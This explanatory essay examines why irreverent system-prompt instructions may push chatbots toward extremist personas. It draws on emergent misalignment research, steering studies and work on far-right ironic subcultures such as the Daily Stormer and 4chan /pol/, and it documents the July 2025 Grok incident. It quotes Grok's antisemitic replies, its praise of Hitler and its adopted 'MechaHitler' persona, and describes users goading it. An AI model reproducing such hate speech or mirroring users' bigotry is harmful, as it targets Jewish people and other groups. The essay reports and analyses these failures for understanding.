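# Why Irreverent Instructions Can Turn Chatbots Toward Extremist Personas Learned From Ironic Online Subcultures

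## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some companies design their chatbots to be irreverent, so that they joke, swear or give offence where competitors would hedge. Some of these chatbots have then begun to write like posters on far-right internet forums. The best-known case is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In early July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI later blamed a few lines of its instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok adopted extremist politics along with the tone xAI had asked for, although none of those lines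 mentions Hitler, Jews or Nazism.

### How developers make a chatbot

Grok, ChatGPT and Claude all run on large language models, programs that take in text and compute which words are likely to come next. Developers build these models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they run the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust it so that its predictions better match the text. *The persona selection model*, a piece for general readers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

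The comparison is fair, but it understates what prediction requires. To predict the next line of an argument on a web forum, a model has to track who is arguing, what each person believes and how each person writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer essay behind Anthropic's piece, gives an example from a model that had only been pretrained. The researchers gave it the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the completed story, David, who secretly wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm reference. A model could hardly produce that ending without some representation of what David wants.

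Developers also decide what goes into pretraining and in what proportion. Snoswell notes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that OpenAI showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because the company considered Wikipedia higher quality. Grok's training text includes posts from X.

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a chosen manner and limits. The developer lays text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", has the model write the Assistant's part, and adjusts the model to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Human reviewers or other AI systems judge the answers. Snoswell explains that they often work from detailed manuals that set out the company's preferred ethical stances.

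Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that might fine-tune a model to find diagnostic markers in radiology scans. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl told the magazine that pretraining and fine-tuning datasets differ in size by many orders of magnitude, which is one reason large effects from small fine-tuning sets have surprised researchers.

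All of this happens before a user types anything. The system prompt is added afterwards. It contains the developer's standing instructions, written in ordinary language, which the software puts in front of every conversation. The model processes them like any other text, and they shift its predictions without altering the model itself. A company can therefore change a system prompt in minutes. xAI added the line about political incorrectness over a weekend and removed it the following Tuesday.

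### Persona, register and the pirate

A persona is a consistent character, with traits, opinions and a voice, that a language model expresses in its output. Anthropic compares personas to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss without supposing that he exists. Similarly, we can call Grok's July 2025 persona a Nazi one, based on the text it produced, without deciding whether the system itself holds opinions.

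Linguists use "register" in a fairly strict sense. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) defines a dialect by the social background of its speakers and a register by the situation in which people speak. A Glaswegian lawyer still speaks the dialect at home but uses the courtroom register only at work. A looser definition is more useful for chatbots, in which a register is a way of speaking or writing that listeners associate with a kind of speaker or setting. The linguistic anthropologist Agha, writing about slang, shows why dialect and register overlap in practice. People describe slang with words that properly describe persons, such as "crude" or "cool", and they speak of teenage slang or doctors' slang. A way of talking thus comes to stand for a type of person, and a speaker can take on that persona by talking that way.

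Registers also differ in subject matter. Grieve and colleagues observe that any group or setting comes to favour words for the things that matter most to it. The ironic extremist register is central to the Grok puzzle. It is the joking, deniable style in which far-right online communities present extremist claims. One well-known place where it is used is /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan.

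A harmless example shows how an instruction about style can also affect the content of a reply. OpenAI's developer guide uses "Talk like a pirate.", an instruction only about how to speak, as its sample standing instruction, followed by a question about whether semicolons are optional in the programming language JavaScript. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, prints one model's reply under a similar instruction, when the user asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model correctly answered none, since helicopters are machines and not food, but it opened with "Matey" and gave "a hearty plate o' grog" as its first example of something fit to eat.

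Neither the system prompt nor the user had mentioned grog, which is also a drink, rum diluted with water, rather than a food. The slip suggests that the word came from its association with pirate talk and not from reasoning about meals. Because the model learned from popular text, that association came mainly from the stock pirate of popular culture rather than from real pirates. The stock pirate owes a great deal to fiction, including Robert Newton's performance as Long John Silver in the 1950 film of *Treasure Island*.

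Some of this extra content is what the user wants. In the April 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models' behaviour, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline to avoid swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing. Most people would read the request the same way. But swearing is not a political opinion, so this example cannot settle whether a tone brings political opinions with it as easily as it brings swearing.

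### Features and steering

Researchers examine a model's internal activity to find out what happens inside it when its manner changes. For each piece of text it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. Single entries seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept or style. It is a combination of entries in which some numbers rise and others fall together in fixed proportions. Some papers call it a "latent".

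The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on recordings of the first one's activity. It rewrites each list of numbers as a sum drawn from a large stock of features, and then tries to rebuild the original list from that sum. If *h* is the recorded activity, the autoencoder looks for

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

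where *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature and each *a* is the strength of that feature at that moment. The word "sparse" refers to the requirement that nearly all the strengths be zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) works with an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B that has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Because so few are active, each has some chance of meaning one thing.

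Researchers label the features that the autoencoder finds. They search a large collection of text for the passages that activate a feature most strongly, read them, and decide what they have in common. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) combined their own reading with descriptions from another AI model. So a label such as "sarcasm" or "toxic persona" is an interpretation, and it can be wrong or too narrow.

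Even a good label for a feature doesn't show what the feature causes. Suppose a feature becomes active whenever a chatbot writes something hateful. The feature may be causing the hateful writing, or it may just track the topic, in which case it would be equally active during a sober history lesson on the Third Reich. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn against this confusion in *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms. They point out that tools meant to detect deception inside a model may respond to villainous characters, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary when there is no deception.

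Steering solves part of this difficulty. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*d*. They leave the prompt and the rest of the model unchanged, so any change in the answers comes from the addition. Marks and colleagues describe earlier experiments with features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, which were strongly active on text in which humans show those traits. When the experimenters added the features, the assistant showed the traits too. Researchers can also subtract a feature from a model that is already misbehaving. If the misbehaviour fades, the feature was helping to sustain it.

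OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", since steering strongly enough to change behaviour sometimes makes the answers break off or stop making sense. Wang and colleagues therefore used only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Steering a feature upwards shows that it can produce a behaviour, but not whether it was involved when a particular chatbot failed in public. Establishing that requires measurements on the chatbot that failed.

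### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazi ideology and called for the enslavement of humans in reply to questions unrelated to code.

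Researchers measure the effect by the misalignment rate, the share of a model's answers that a grader, usually another language model, judges both harmful and coherent. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% for the insecure-code model on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for GPT-4o before the fine-tuning. Quanta Magazine reported a rate of 5.9% on a larger set. The rate also depends on how the answers are graded. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons between models in the same paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

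*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason such narrow training has such broad effects "remains contested". The effect matters for irreverent chatbots because it is the best-studied case of a model acquiring an ugly character that nobody specified. The parallel is imperfect because emergent misalignment results from fine-tuning, which changes the model, while the lines that xAI blamed were instructions, which do not.

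### Four explanations

Four explanations of the slide from irreverence into extremism are on offer.

- The instruction selects a learned character: on this hypothesis, persona selection, a model has learned many personas in pretraining, and a request for irreverence picks out one whose usual opinions are extremist.
- The chatbot mirrors the surrounding posts, reproducing the tone and views of the text in front of it, as xAI implied when it said that an update had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", a statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.
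- The maker's training and aims did it, since a company that selects the data, writes the marking manuals and drafts the instructions with a political purpose will, as Snoswell argues of xAI, get a chatbot that reflects that purpose.
- There is no stable character at all, only a loss of trained restraint, a possibility that Gupta and colleagues raise for emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning may simply wear away what post-training had put in place.

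More than one of these can be true of the same event. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes how new training can overwrite a model's safety training and allow behaviour that resembles patterns from pretraining. In that case, the model has lost its restraint and something it learned earlier has taken over. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathers had both probably played a part. A company's instructions can also cause mirroring. Another line that xAI blamed told Grok to take in the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response".

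## How far-right irony works online

Someone who makes a cruel remark can claim to be "only joking" if people react badly. Far-right communities online turned this common excuse into a method of recruitment, and one recruiter wrote the method down.

### The Daily Stormer style guide

Andrew Anglin founded the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website named after the Nazi tabloid *Der Stürmer*. In December 2017, HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* made public the site's 17-page style guide for writers. Parts of the guide are ordinary blogging advice, with detailed rules on grammar, formatting and spelling. The rest explains how to make antisemitism entertaining to people who do not yet believe in it.

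The philosopher Sinokki (2025) quotes Anglin's main instructions in *Welcome to the Dark Side*. Anglin wanted a light tone because most people are uncomfortable with "vitriolic, raging nonironic hatred". He wanted racial slurs to sound half-joking, and said newcomers "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". Anglin compared the humour to the cherry flavour in children's medicine.

Swastikas and pictures of Hitler were all over the site, but the joking left it unclear whether the writers meant what they wrote. Sinokki describes an article about an airline passenger whom the crew removed after a racist tirade. The headline called him a "Reasonable Man", which could be sarcasm, and the text praised him for speaking truth to power just above a picture of Hitler giving a speech. Anyone who objects to such an article must first argue about whether it is serious.

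Anglin also told his writers to show that they knew the stereotypes of hateful people and to mock them, according to Big If True's *The problem with covering the alt-right* (2017). A writer who plays a cartoon Nazi seems to be laughing at Nazis, but Anglin wrote in the guide that this was "obviously a ploy" and that he really did want to murder Jews.

Insiders need to recognise one another while outsiders stay unsure, and a very small signal is enough. The site's administrator offered writers $14.88 for each article he accepted. A stranger would just find the sum odd, but HuffPost explains that 14 refers to a white supremacist slogan of fourteen words and 88 to "Heil Hitler", since H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Readers who smile at the fee show which community they learned the code from. Sinokki, drawing on the philosopher Ted Cohen, argues that people who laugh at the same joke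 discover a shared outlook, and that this sense of company attracted aggrieved young men to the site. Some of them later met in person. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, counted more than 30 of the site's local "book clubs" in 2016 and 2017.

Anglin expected his readers to change slowly. In the passage that Salon (2017) quotes, he says that curiosity or "the naughty humor" first draws readers in, and that repeating the same points, applied each time to current events, then persuades them. For example, he wanted writers to always describe Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, as a heroic freedom fighter. Anglin reasoned that people would assume this was a joke, but that part of their brain would not.

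Anglin's guide is strong evidence of what he intended, but it doesn't reliably show what happened to his readers, because he was describing his own technique and had every reason to think it clever.

### Poe's law

In 2005, during an online argument about creationism, Nathan Poe remarked that some reader would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it included a smiley or another obvious sign of humour. Internet users generalised the remark into Poe's law, which holds that parody and sincerity look alike without a marker of intent. Readers therefore mistake jokes for sincere statements, and they also excuse expressions of real belief as humour.

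The linguistic anthropologist Gal (2018) notes in *Registers in Circulation* that a parodist presents a performance as the same thing as its target, and the humour comes from the audience noticing a difference. Exaggeration usually supplies that difference. A comedian can mock a cautious politician by being more cautious than any real person would be, but someone who advocates genocide is harder to exaggerate. Anglin narrowed the difference further by telling his writers that the more hyperbole they used the better, even where the result was ridiculous, so their sincere articles already looked like parodies.

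Readers can often tell whether an extremist statement is satirical or sincere by checking whether the writer is a known satirist or a known neo-Nazi. Poe's law, the observation that parody of extremism is hard to distinguish from sincere extremism, therefore matters most where writers are anonymous and have no posting history.

### Enregisterment

Readers who can't tell whether a writer is serious may still be able to tell from the wording what sort of person the writer is, or is pretending to be. In *The social life of cultural value*, Agha (2003) uses the term "enregisterment" for the process by which a way of speaking becomes associated with a kind of person.

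Agha's main case is Received Pronunciation, the British accent that listeners associate with high class and good education. In the seventeenth century, English had no widely recognised standard pronunciation. By the end of the nineteenth, this accent gave access to senior posts in government and the military. It gained those associations largely because people talked and wrote about it, as they still do in novels, newspaper columns and letters of complaint to the BBC. One estimate he cites is that no more than 3% of Britons fully command the accent, yet nearly everyone in Britain recognises it. People can therefore learn what a way of speaking stands for without belonging to the group that speaks it.

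Humour helps to spread these associations. Agha describes how the British popular press misspells words to represent upper-class speech, which invites readers to infer that the speaker is pompous or out of touch. The press never says so outright and presents the misspellings as harmless fun, so nobody can be held to account for the insult. Anglin's writers relied on the same protection for much nastier material.

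How precisely listeners can place a speaker depends on what they have heard before. Agha quotes the phonetician John Wells, who observed that a working-class Liverpool accent sounds British to someone from Chicago, English to a Glaswegian and working-class to another Liverpudlian. All three listeners are right. Similarly, a parent may notice only rudeness in a teenager's posts, while someone who has spent months on far-right forums would recognise the style of a particular forum.

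People recognise a register by forms that occur together, as Gal notes, and most signs of the ironic extremist register are weak on their own. Fans of all kinds write overblown praise, and plenty of people who are not Nazis have played a villain for laughs. But few kinds of speaker would write a post that greets a dictator with mock enthusiasm, is signed with a comic villain's name and includes a number that only regulars understand. "MechaHitler", the name that Grok gave itself, fits a comic villain. It comes from the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, in which Hitler appears in a robotic suit.

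Agha (2015) argues in *Tropes of Slang* that slang always exists at a "value boundary", where at least one group looks down on it and at least one other group prizes it. Outsiders' disapproval is probably much of the attraction of the ironic extremist register, since using a phrase that appals outsiders shows that the speaker is not one of them.

Phrases can also spread beyond the group they were first associated with. Gal traces a Hungarian compound that joins a pejorative name for Roma to the word for crime, implying that crime is in their nature. When the term entered political discourse in 2006, it clearly marked its user as a supporter of Jobbik, a new extreme-right party. Mainstream news outlets had hardly used it before then, but over the next four years they typically printed it 20 to 40 times a month, and sometimes as many as 200. By 2014 almost everyone in Hungarian politics was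 using it, including liberal magazines reporting on a study that found no such phenomenon. Jobbik won 20% of the vote in that year's parliamentary election, though Gal does not claim that the phrase caused the party's rise. The phrase was not humorous, so the case suggests that repetition can make more things acceptable to say even without jokes. It also suggests that the further a phrase spreads, the less people can infer about someone who uses it.

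### The "Politically Incorrect" board

Christopher Poole launched 4chan in October 2003 for discussions of anime and manga, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), but it grew to cover technology, politics and many other subjects. "Politically incorrect" can describe anything from a tactless remark to a principled dissent, but it is also the name of 4chan's /pol/ board, which has its own regulars and vocabulary. xAI used the same phrase in its instruction to Grok.

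4chan's design suits deniable speech. Hardly anyone posts under a name. Each new reply moves a thread to the top of the board, up to a limit of 300 replies, while neglected threads sink and disappear, so posts that provoke a reaction stay visible longer. Even popular threads are deleted within days of going inactive. 4chan also moderates /pol/ very lightly, treating it as a "containment board" that keeps the most distasteful talk away from the rest of the site.

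Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) report these details in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. They built an archive of the board before its posts could vanish, using software that checked the list of live threads every five minutes and saved each thread once it was no longer active. The archive holds 134.5 million posts from about 3.3 million threads, written between June 2016 and November 2019. A programmer later trained a model called GPT-4chan on it.

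The researchers scored every post that contained text with Google's Perspective, a tool that rates comments from 0 to 1. Although the board is notorious for abuse, only 37% of posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 27% did for severe toxicity, a stricter measure that makes more allowance for friendly swearing.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Perspective's toxicity score measures how rude or disrespectful a comment is, not how bigoted it is. *Beyond Hate* (2026) shows the difference using a well-known collection of hateful memes. It labelled memes separately for incivility (tone) and intolerance (content), then compared each label with the collection's original judgements of what was hateful. Intolerance alone matched those judgements 89% of the time, with a correlation of 0.76. Requiring incivility as well made the match slightly worse, and incivility alone had a much lower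 correlation. A light-hearted antisemitic joke of the sort Anglin wanted could therefore score low for toxicity, while a furious argument about football scored high.

The board's vocabulary is a better guide to its politics. Papasavva and colleagues used software to pick out the names in the posts. Excluding number words, the three most common were Trump, the US and Jews. Jews were mentioned in 963,398 posts, nearly as many as the US. The researchers also ran a topic model, which groups words that often appear in the same posts. The top word in one group for 2019 was "base", which almost certainly stands for "based", a slang compliment for someone who states an unpopular opinion without apology. It had the highest weight of any word in the researchers' lists, which covered four years. Many people say "based" without thinking of politics, but on /pol/ the model grouped it with "cringe", "incel"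 and "redpill", a term for converting someone to a far-right or anti-feminist view of the world.

In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) measured how far humour from /pol/ spreads. They gathered 160 million images posted over 13 months from July 2016 on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network that attracts the far right. They used software to give each image a short fingerprint, grouped near-copies by fingerprint, and took the names of the memes from the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme. They then fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each posting briefly raises the chance of further postings on the same site and on others. The model uses the timing of the postings to estimate how likely each community is to have started a given chain.

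/pol/ had the largest overall influence on the spread of racist and political memes, but only through sheer volume. For every 100 memes posted on /pol/, the researchers estimated that its influence led to only about 4 postings on other sites. The figure was about 12 for most of Reddit and about 46 for The_Donald, a pro-Trump section of Reddit that they counted separately. For memes that Know Your Meme tagged as racist or antisemitic, the /pol/ figure was only about 1. Most of what is posted on /pol/ never reaches other sites, and the openly racist memes spread least. The researchers compare the process to natural selection. The study covered only memes that had appeared on /pol/, Gab or The_Donald, so its results do not describe internet humour in general.

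### Effects on the audience

Sinokki's account of how a joke could carry an ideology starts from the theory that a joke combines two ways of seeing a situation that do not normally fit together. Finns tell many jokes about Swedes, for instance, and foreigners who do not know the stereotypes cannot see what is funny. In an extremist joke, one of the two views is the ideology itself, so listeners must briefly see the world through it to get the joke. Sinokki stresses that this is not the same as accepting the ideology, since an antiracist may understand a racist joke and refuse to find it funny, but he regards the ability to see the world this way as a crucial first step.

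Sinokki adds two hypotheses from psychology about why listeners might fail to object. One is that people do not scrutinise humour because they do not take it seriously. The other, from the communication scholar Dannagal Young, is that working out a joke uses mental effort that listeners would need to argue back. Sinokki does not choose between them and concedes that his conclusion is "rather theoretical". Even if both are right, they explain why people let a claim pass, but not why they would believe it.

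Experiments on disparaging humour have mostly used milder material than Anglin's. In 2008 the psychologist Thomas Ford and his colleagues published two experiments on sexist humour. In one, participants read sexist jokes, non-humorous sexist statements, or neutral jokes, and then said how much money they would give to a women's organisation. Men's scores on a questionnaire about hostility to women predicted the amount, but only after the sexist jokes. In the other, participants watched comedy sketches and then divided budget cuts among five student organisations. After sexist sketches, but not neutral ones, the more hostile men made deeper cuts to the women's organisation. They also tended to think that others present would approve, and this perceived approval statistically explained the link between hostility and the cuts.

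Ford argues that people infer from a joke what those around them will tolerate, so those who already hold a prejudice feel free to act on it. This effect is narrower than converting people to a prejudice, and other research gives reason to doubt that jokes do that quickly. In three experiments from 1999, James Olson, Gregory Maio and Karen Hobden found that disparaging jokes had almost no effect on stereotypes or attitudes. But the jokes were about men and lawyers, so the result may not apply to groups that face more serious prejudice.

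The experiments therefore support part of Anglin's theory. Joking can make prejudiced people more willing to act on their prejudice. The laboratory sessions were too brief to show whether years of such joking can also give people a prejudice they did not have.

### Mask or play

Scholars and journalists disagree about what the irony is for. One view is that it disguises sincere beliefs. HuffPost tells readers who wonder whether such writers mean it that "they always, always do". The style guide is the best evidence for this view, because a leading practitioner uses it to tell colleagues that the joking is a trick. The violence connected with these forums also supports it. *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw, 2020) notes links between the /pol/ boards of 4chan and its even less regulated rival 8chan and three mass shootings in 2019, at mosques in Christchurch, a synagogue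 in Poway and a Walmart in El Paso. Users of the boards circulated and idolised the gunmen's manifestos.

On the other view, much of the material began as detached play. The media scholar Whitney Phillips studied the trolls of early 4chan and, in a 2015 book, described people who would say anything for "lulz", meaning laughter at somebody else's distress. They treated the troll as a role separate from their ordinary selves and targeted whatever would upset people most. On this view, some participants later came to mean what they had been saying, while others drifted away. In 2019 Phillips argued that the play had itself done harm, because people who laughed along with early internet culture, herself included, had made it easier for real bigotry to pass as more joking.

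The two views conflict less than they seem to. Anglin wrote for readers who were "just becoming aware of this type of thinking", so his plan assumed they came for the jokes. HuffPost's "always" is a fair description of Anglin, but a guide for one website's writers cannot show what millions of anonymous posters believed. In a single thread, one person may be recruiting, another joking, and a third no longer sure which he is doing.

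Posts on /pol/ display the flag of the country they seem to come from, but users can choose a "troll flag" instead. In January 2020 the options included Pirate, Tree Hugger, Communist and Nazi. Papasavva and colleagues found that Nazi was the most popular choice, with about 1.2 million posts. The term "troll flag" presents the choice as a joke, but the flag also suits sincere Nazis. Nothing in the data distinguishes them from users who are joking, so it is hard to count either group.

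The far right in Russia has less reason to disguise its views with humour. For *Strong men create good memes*, Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026) collected 404,013 images posted on 31 far-right Telegram channels between February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and November 2025. They used face recognition to find pictures of five politicians, grouped similar images by software and then examined the groups by eye. The memes tended to present Putin as heroic and his opponents as corrupt, weak or less than human. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, appeared partly as a figure of fun, a drinker whose threatening posts were already memes. Most of these channels support the government and push its messages to an extreme, so their jokes can hardly serve to hide views that the state itself promotes. The jokes seem instead to make those views enjoyable and to distinguish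 friends from enemies, as Sinokki also finds in the Daily Stormer's humour.

Researchers have studied American and English-language forums far more than others, and have done little work on extremist memes in general. In their survey of the field, *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes*, Sharma, Alam and colleagues (2022) listed extremism among the subjects that researchers had largely neglected, partly because they lacked suitable datasets.

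### Words without intentions

To judge whether a poster is serious, a person can ask him, read what else he has written or wait to see what he does. A language model in pretraining has only the text. If a bored teenager and a committed neo-Nazi post the same sentence in the same thread, training on either post affects the model in the same way.

Voué and colleagues demonstrated how much a program can learn from words alone. They collected more than 30 million messages posted on the /pol/ boards of 4chan and 8chan between November 2013 and August 2019, about 90% of them from 4chan. They then trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 150 numbers. The training program uses the five words on either side of each word and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar surroundings. It has no dictionary and no information about the people who wrote the messages.

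The program nevertheless rated the boards' favourite insult for weak or effeminate men as similar to "loser" and "weakling", scoring 0.7 for each on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also report that a slur against black people and a slur against gay men often occur in similar sentences on these boards, but seldom on other social media. A program that learns from the boards will pick up that association whether or not the posters were joking.

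Modern language models are far more capable than word embeddings, and they can use clues to a writer's intentions when the text contains them, such as the name of a satirical newspaper on an article or a reply complaining that someone has missed the joke. But posts on /pol/ have no bylines, and nothing connects most users' posts in one thread to their posts in another, while Anglin's writers left out such clues on purpose.

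Sinokki's point about understanding jokes also applies to prediction. To predict the punchline of an antisemitic joke, a model must draw on the stereotype, as a listener must to get the joke, but neither has to believe it. However much of this writing a model is trained on, the joking manner and the extremist claims appear in the same sentences, with no labels showing which writers were serious.

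## The documented incidents

When a user on X tags Grok in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, it replies publicly in the same thread, usually in fewer than 450 characters. Each reply depends on xAI's instructions, how xAI trained the model, and the posts users have shown it. Outsiders can read most of the posts and some of the instructions, but they know very little about the training. These three factors are also useful for comparing Grok with other chatbots that have gone wrong.

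### Grok before 8 July 2025

The July episode followed a dispute about political violence in the United States. In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Czopek found falsehoods among the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether any of this material was used to train the model running in July.

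On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and told users to expect a difference. Users noticed one within two days. TechCrunch reported on 6 July that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In a thread about films, Grok wrote of "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood, and when a user asked whether a particular group was responsible, it pointed to Jewish executives. Both answers read like short briefings, not jokes, and attributed their claims to critics and reports.

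At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday, xAI added several lines to the Grok system prompt that it publishes online. The Verge quoted them in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). xAI told Grok to conduct a "deep analysis" of questions about current events or statistics, using sources "representing all parties", and to assume, without telling the user, that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". These lines are about evidence and sources, and none of them mentions jokes, slang or a particular voice. The Verge added that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

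Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots but that this update was more aggressive than earlier ones. The New York Times later tried to measure such shifts by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface and supplied xAI's system prompts from different dates. According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, saying it lacked "neutral statistics", but answered the question with the 6 July prompt. The Times concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. The test used the published instructions, and its questions did not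 come from threads on X.

### The restored instructions

A separate change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. According to xAI, an update to the software that prepares text for the Grok account accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. xAI called these instructions "deprecated", meaning they were no longer supposed to be used, and said the underlying language model had not changed.

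xAI later published the block. It described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" that could joke when appropriate, told it like it is and was willing to offend the politically correct. It told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Some lines on formatting told Grok to work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them, to reply "just like a human", and to keep the reply engaging. Grok was also not to include links or citations.

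The restored block differed a good deal from the lines xAI had published on Sunday. Those lines called for well-supported claims, whereas the block called for attitude and for replies that matched the user's tone. The phrase "politically incorrect" appears only in the published lines, and "based" only in the block. xAI said the update had appended the old text, so Grok was probably running on both sets of instructions for much of 8 July. A Fortune article from that day, published before xAI had explained anything, gives some outside support for the block's age. It mentioned a prompt update from two months earlier that had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the block contains a similar line.

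Press accounts often confuse the outdated instruction that xAI blamed with a two-day-old line that xAI had added on purpose. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, for example, reports xAI's explanation that an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt, but then cites the newer line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements.

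### The posts of 8 July

The most widely shared exchange began when a troll account on X, under the name Cindy Steinberg, called the children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". The woman in its profile photograph later said that someone had used her picture without her knowledge. Grok tagged the account while claiming to identify a different woman in a screenshot from a video, and wrote that she was "gleefully celebrating" the deaths of white children. NPR, in a report published by Michigan Public, traced what seemed to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods.

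Grok then commented on the surname: "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what it meant, it replied that Steinberg is an Ashkenazi Jewish name and added a series of antisemitic stereotypes. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, wrote that "incredible things" were happening. A user replying to Torba asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem". Grok answered that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and using camps.

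Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and some users got it to write violent rape narratives about real people. In at least one exchange, a user also introduced the name "MechaHitler" by making Grok choose between it and a mocking Jewish counterpart. Grok chose "MechaHitler" and described the character as "engineered for maximum based output". However, Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting.

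Around 6 p.m. Eastern time, according to Czopek, the Grok account called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. xAI says it shut off Grok's replies on X at 6:13 p.m. Eastern (3:13 p.m. Pacific). At about 7 p.m., the account said work was under way to remove the "inappropriate posts" and that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A staff member presumably wrote this, since xAI had already switched off the bot's ordinary replies. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that day.

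*Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the same day, as it had planned before the episode.

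### xAI's apology

Late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours. This matches the other times xAI gave, since 11 p.m. on Monday to 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday is 16 hours and 13 minutes. The company also said that no other service using its models had been affected.

xAI said it ran "multiple ablations" to find the cause, meaning that it removed parts of the instructions and checked how the replies changed. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend, another to reflect a post's tone, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, and to set aside its "core values" to make a reply engaging. The three lines did not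 include the phrase "maximally based", although it was in the restored block. They also did not include the published line about political incorrectness, which was not in that block. xAI did not publish the test results, and critics dispute its account, partly because some antisemitic replies came before the update.

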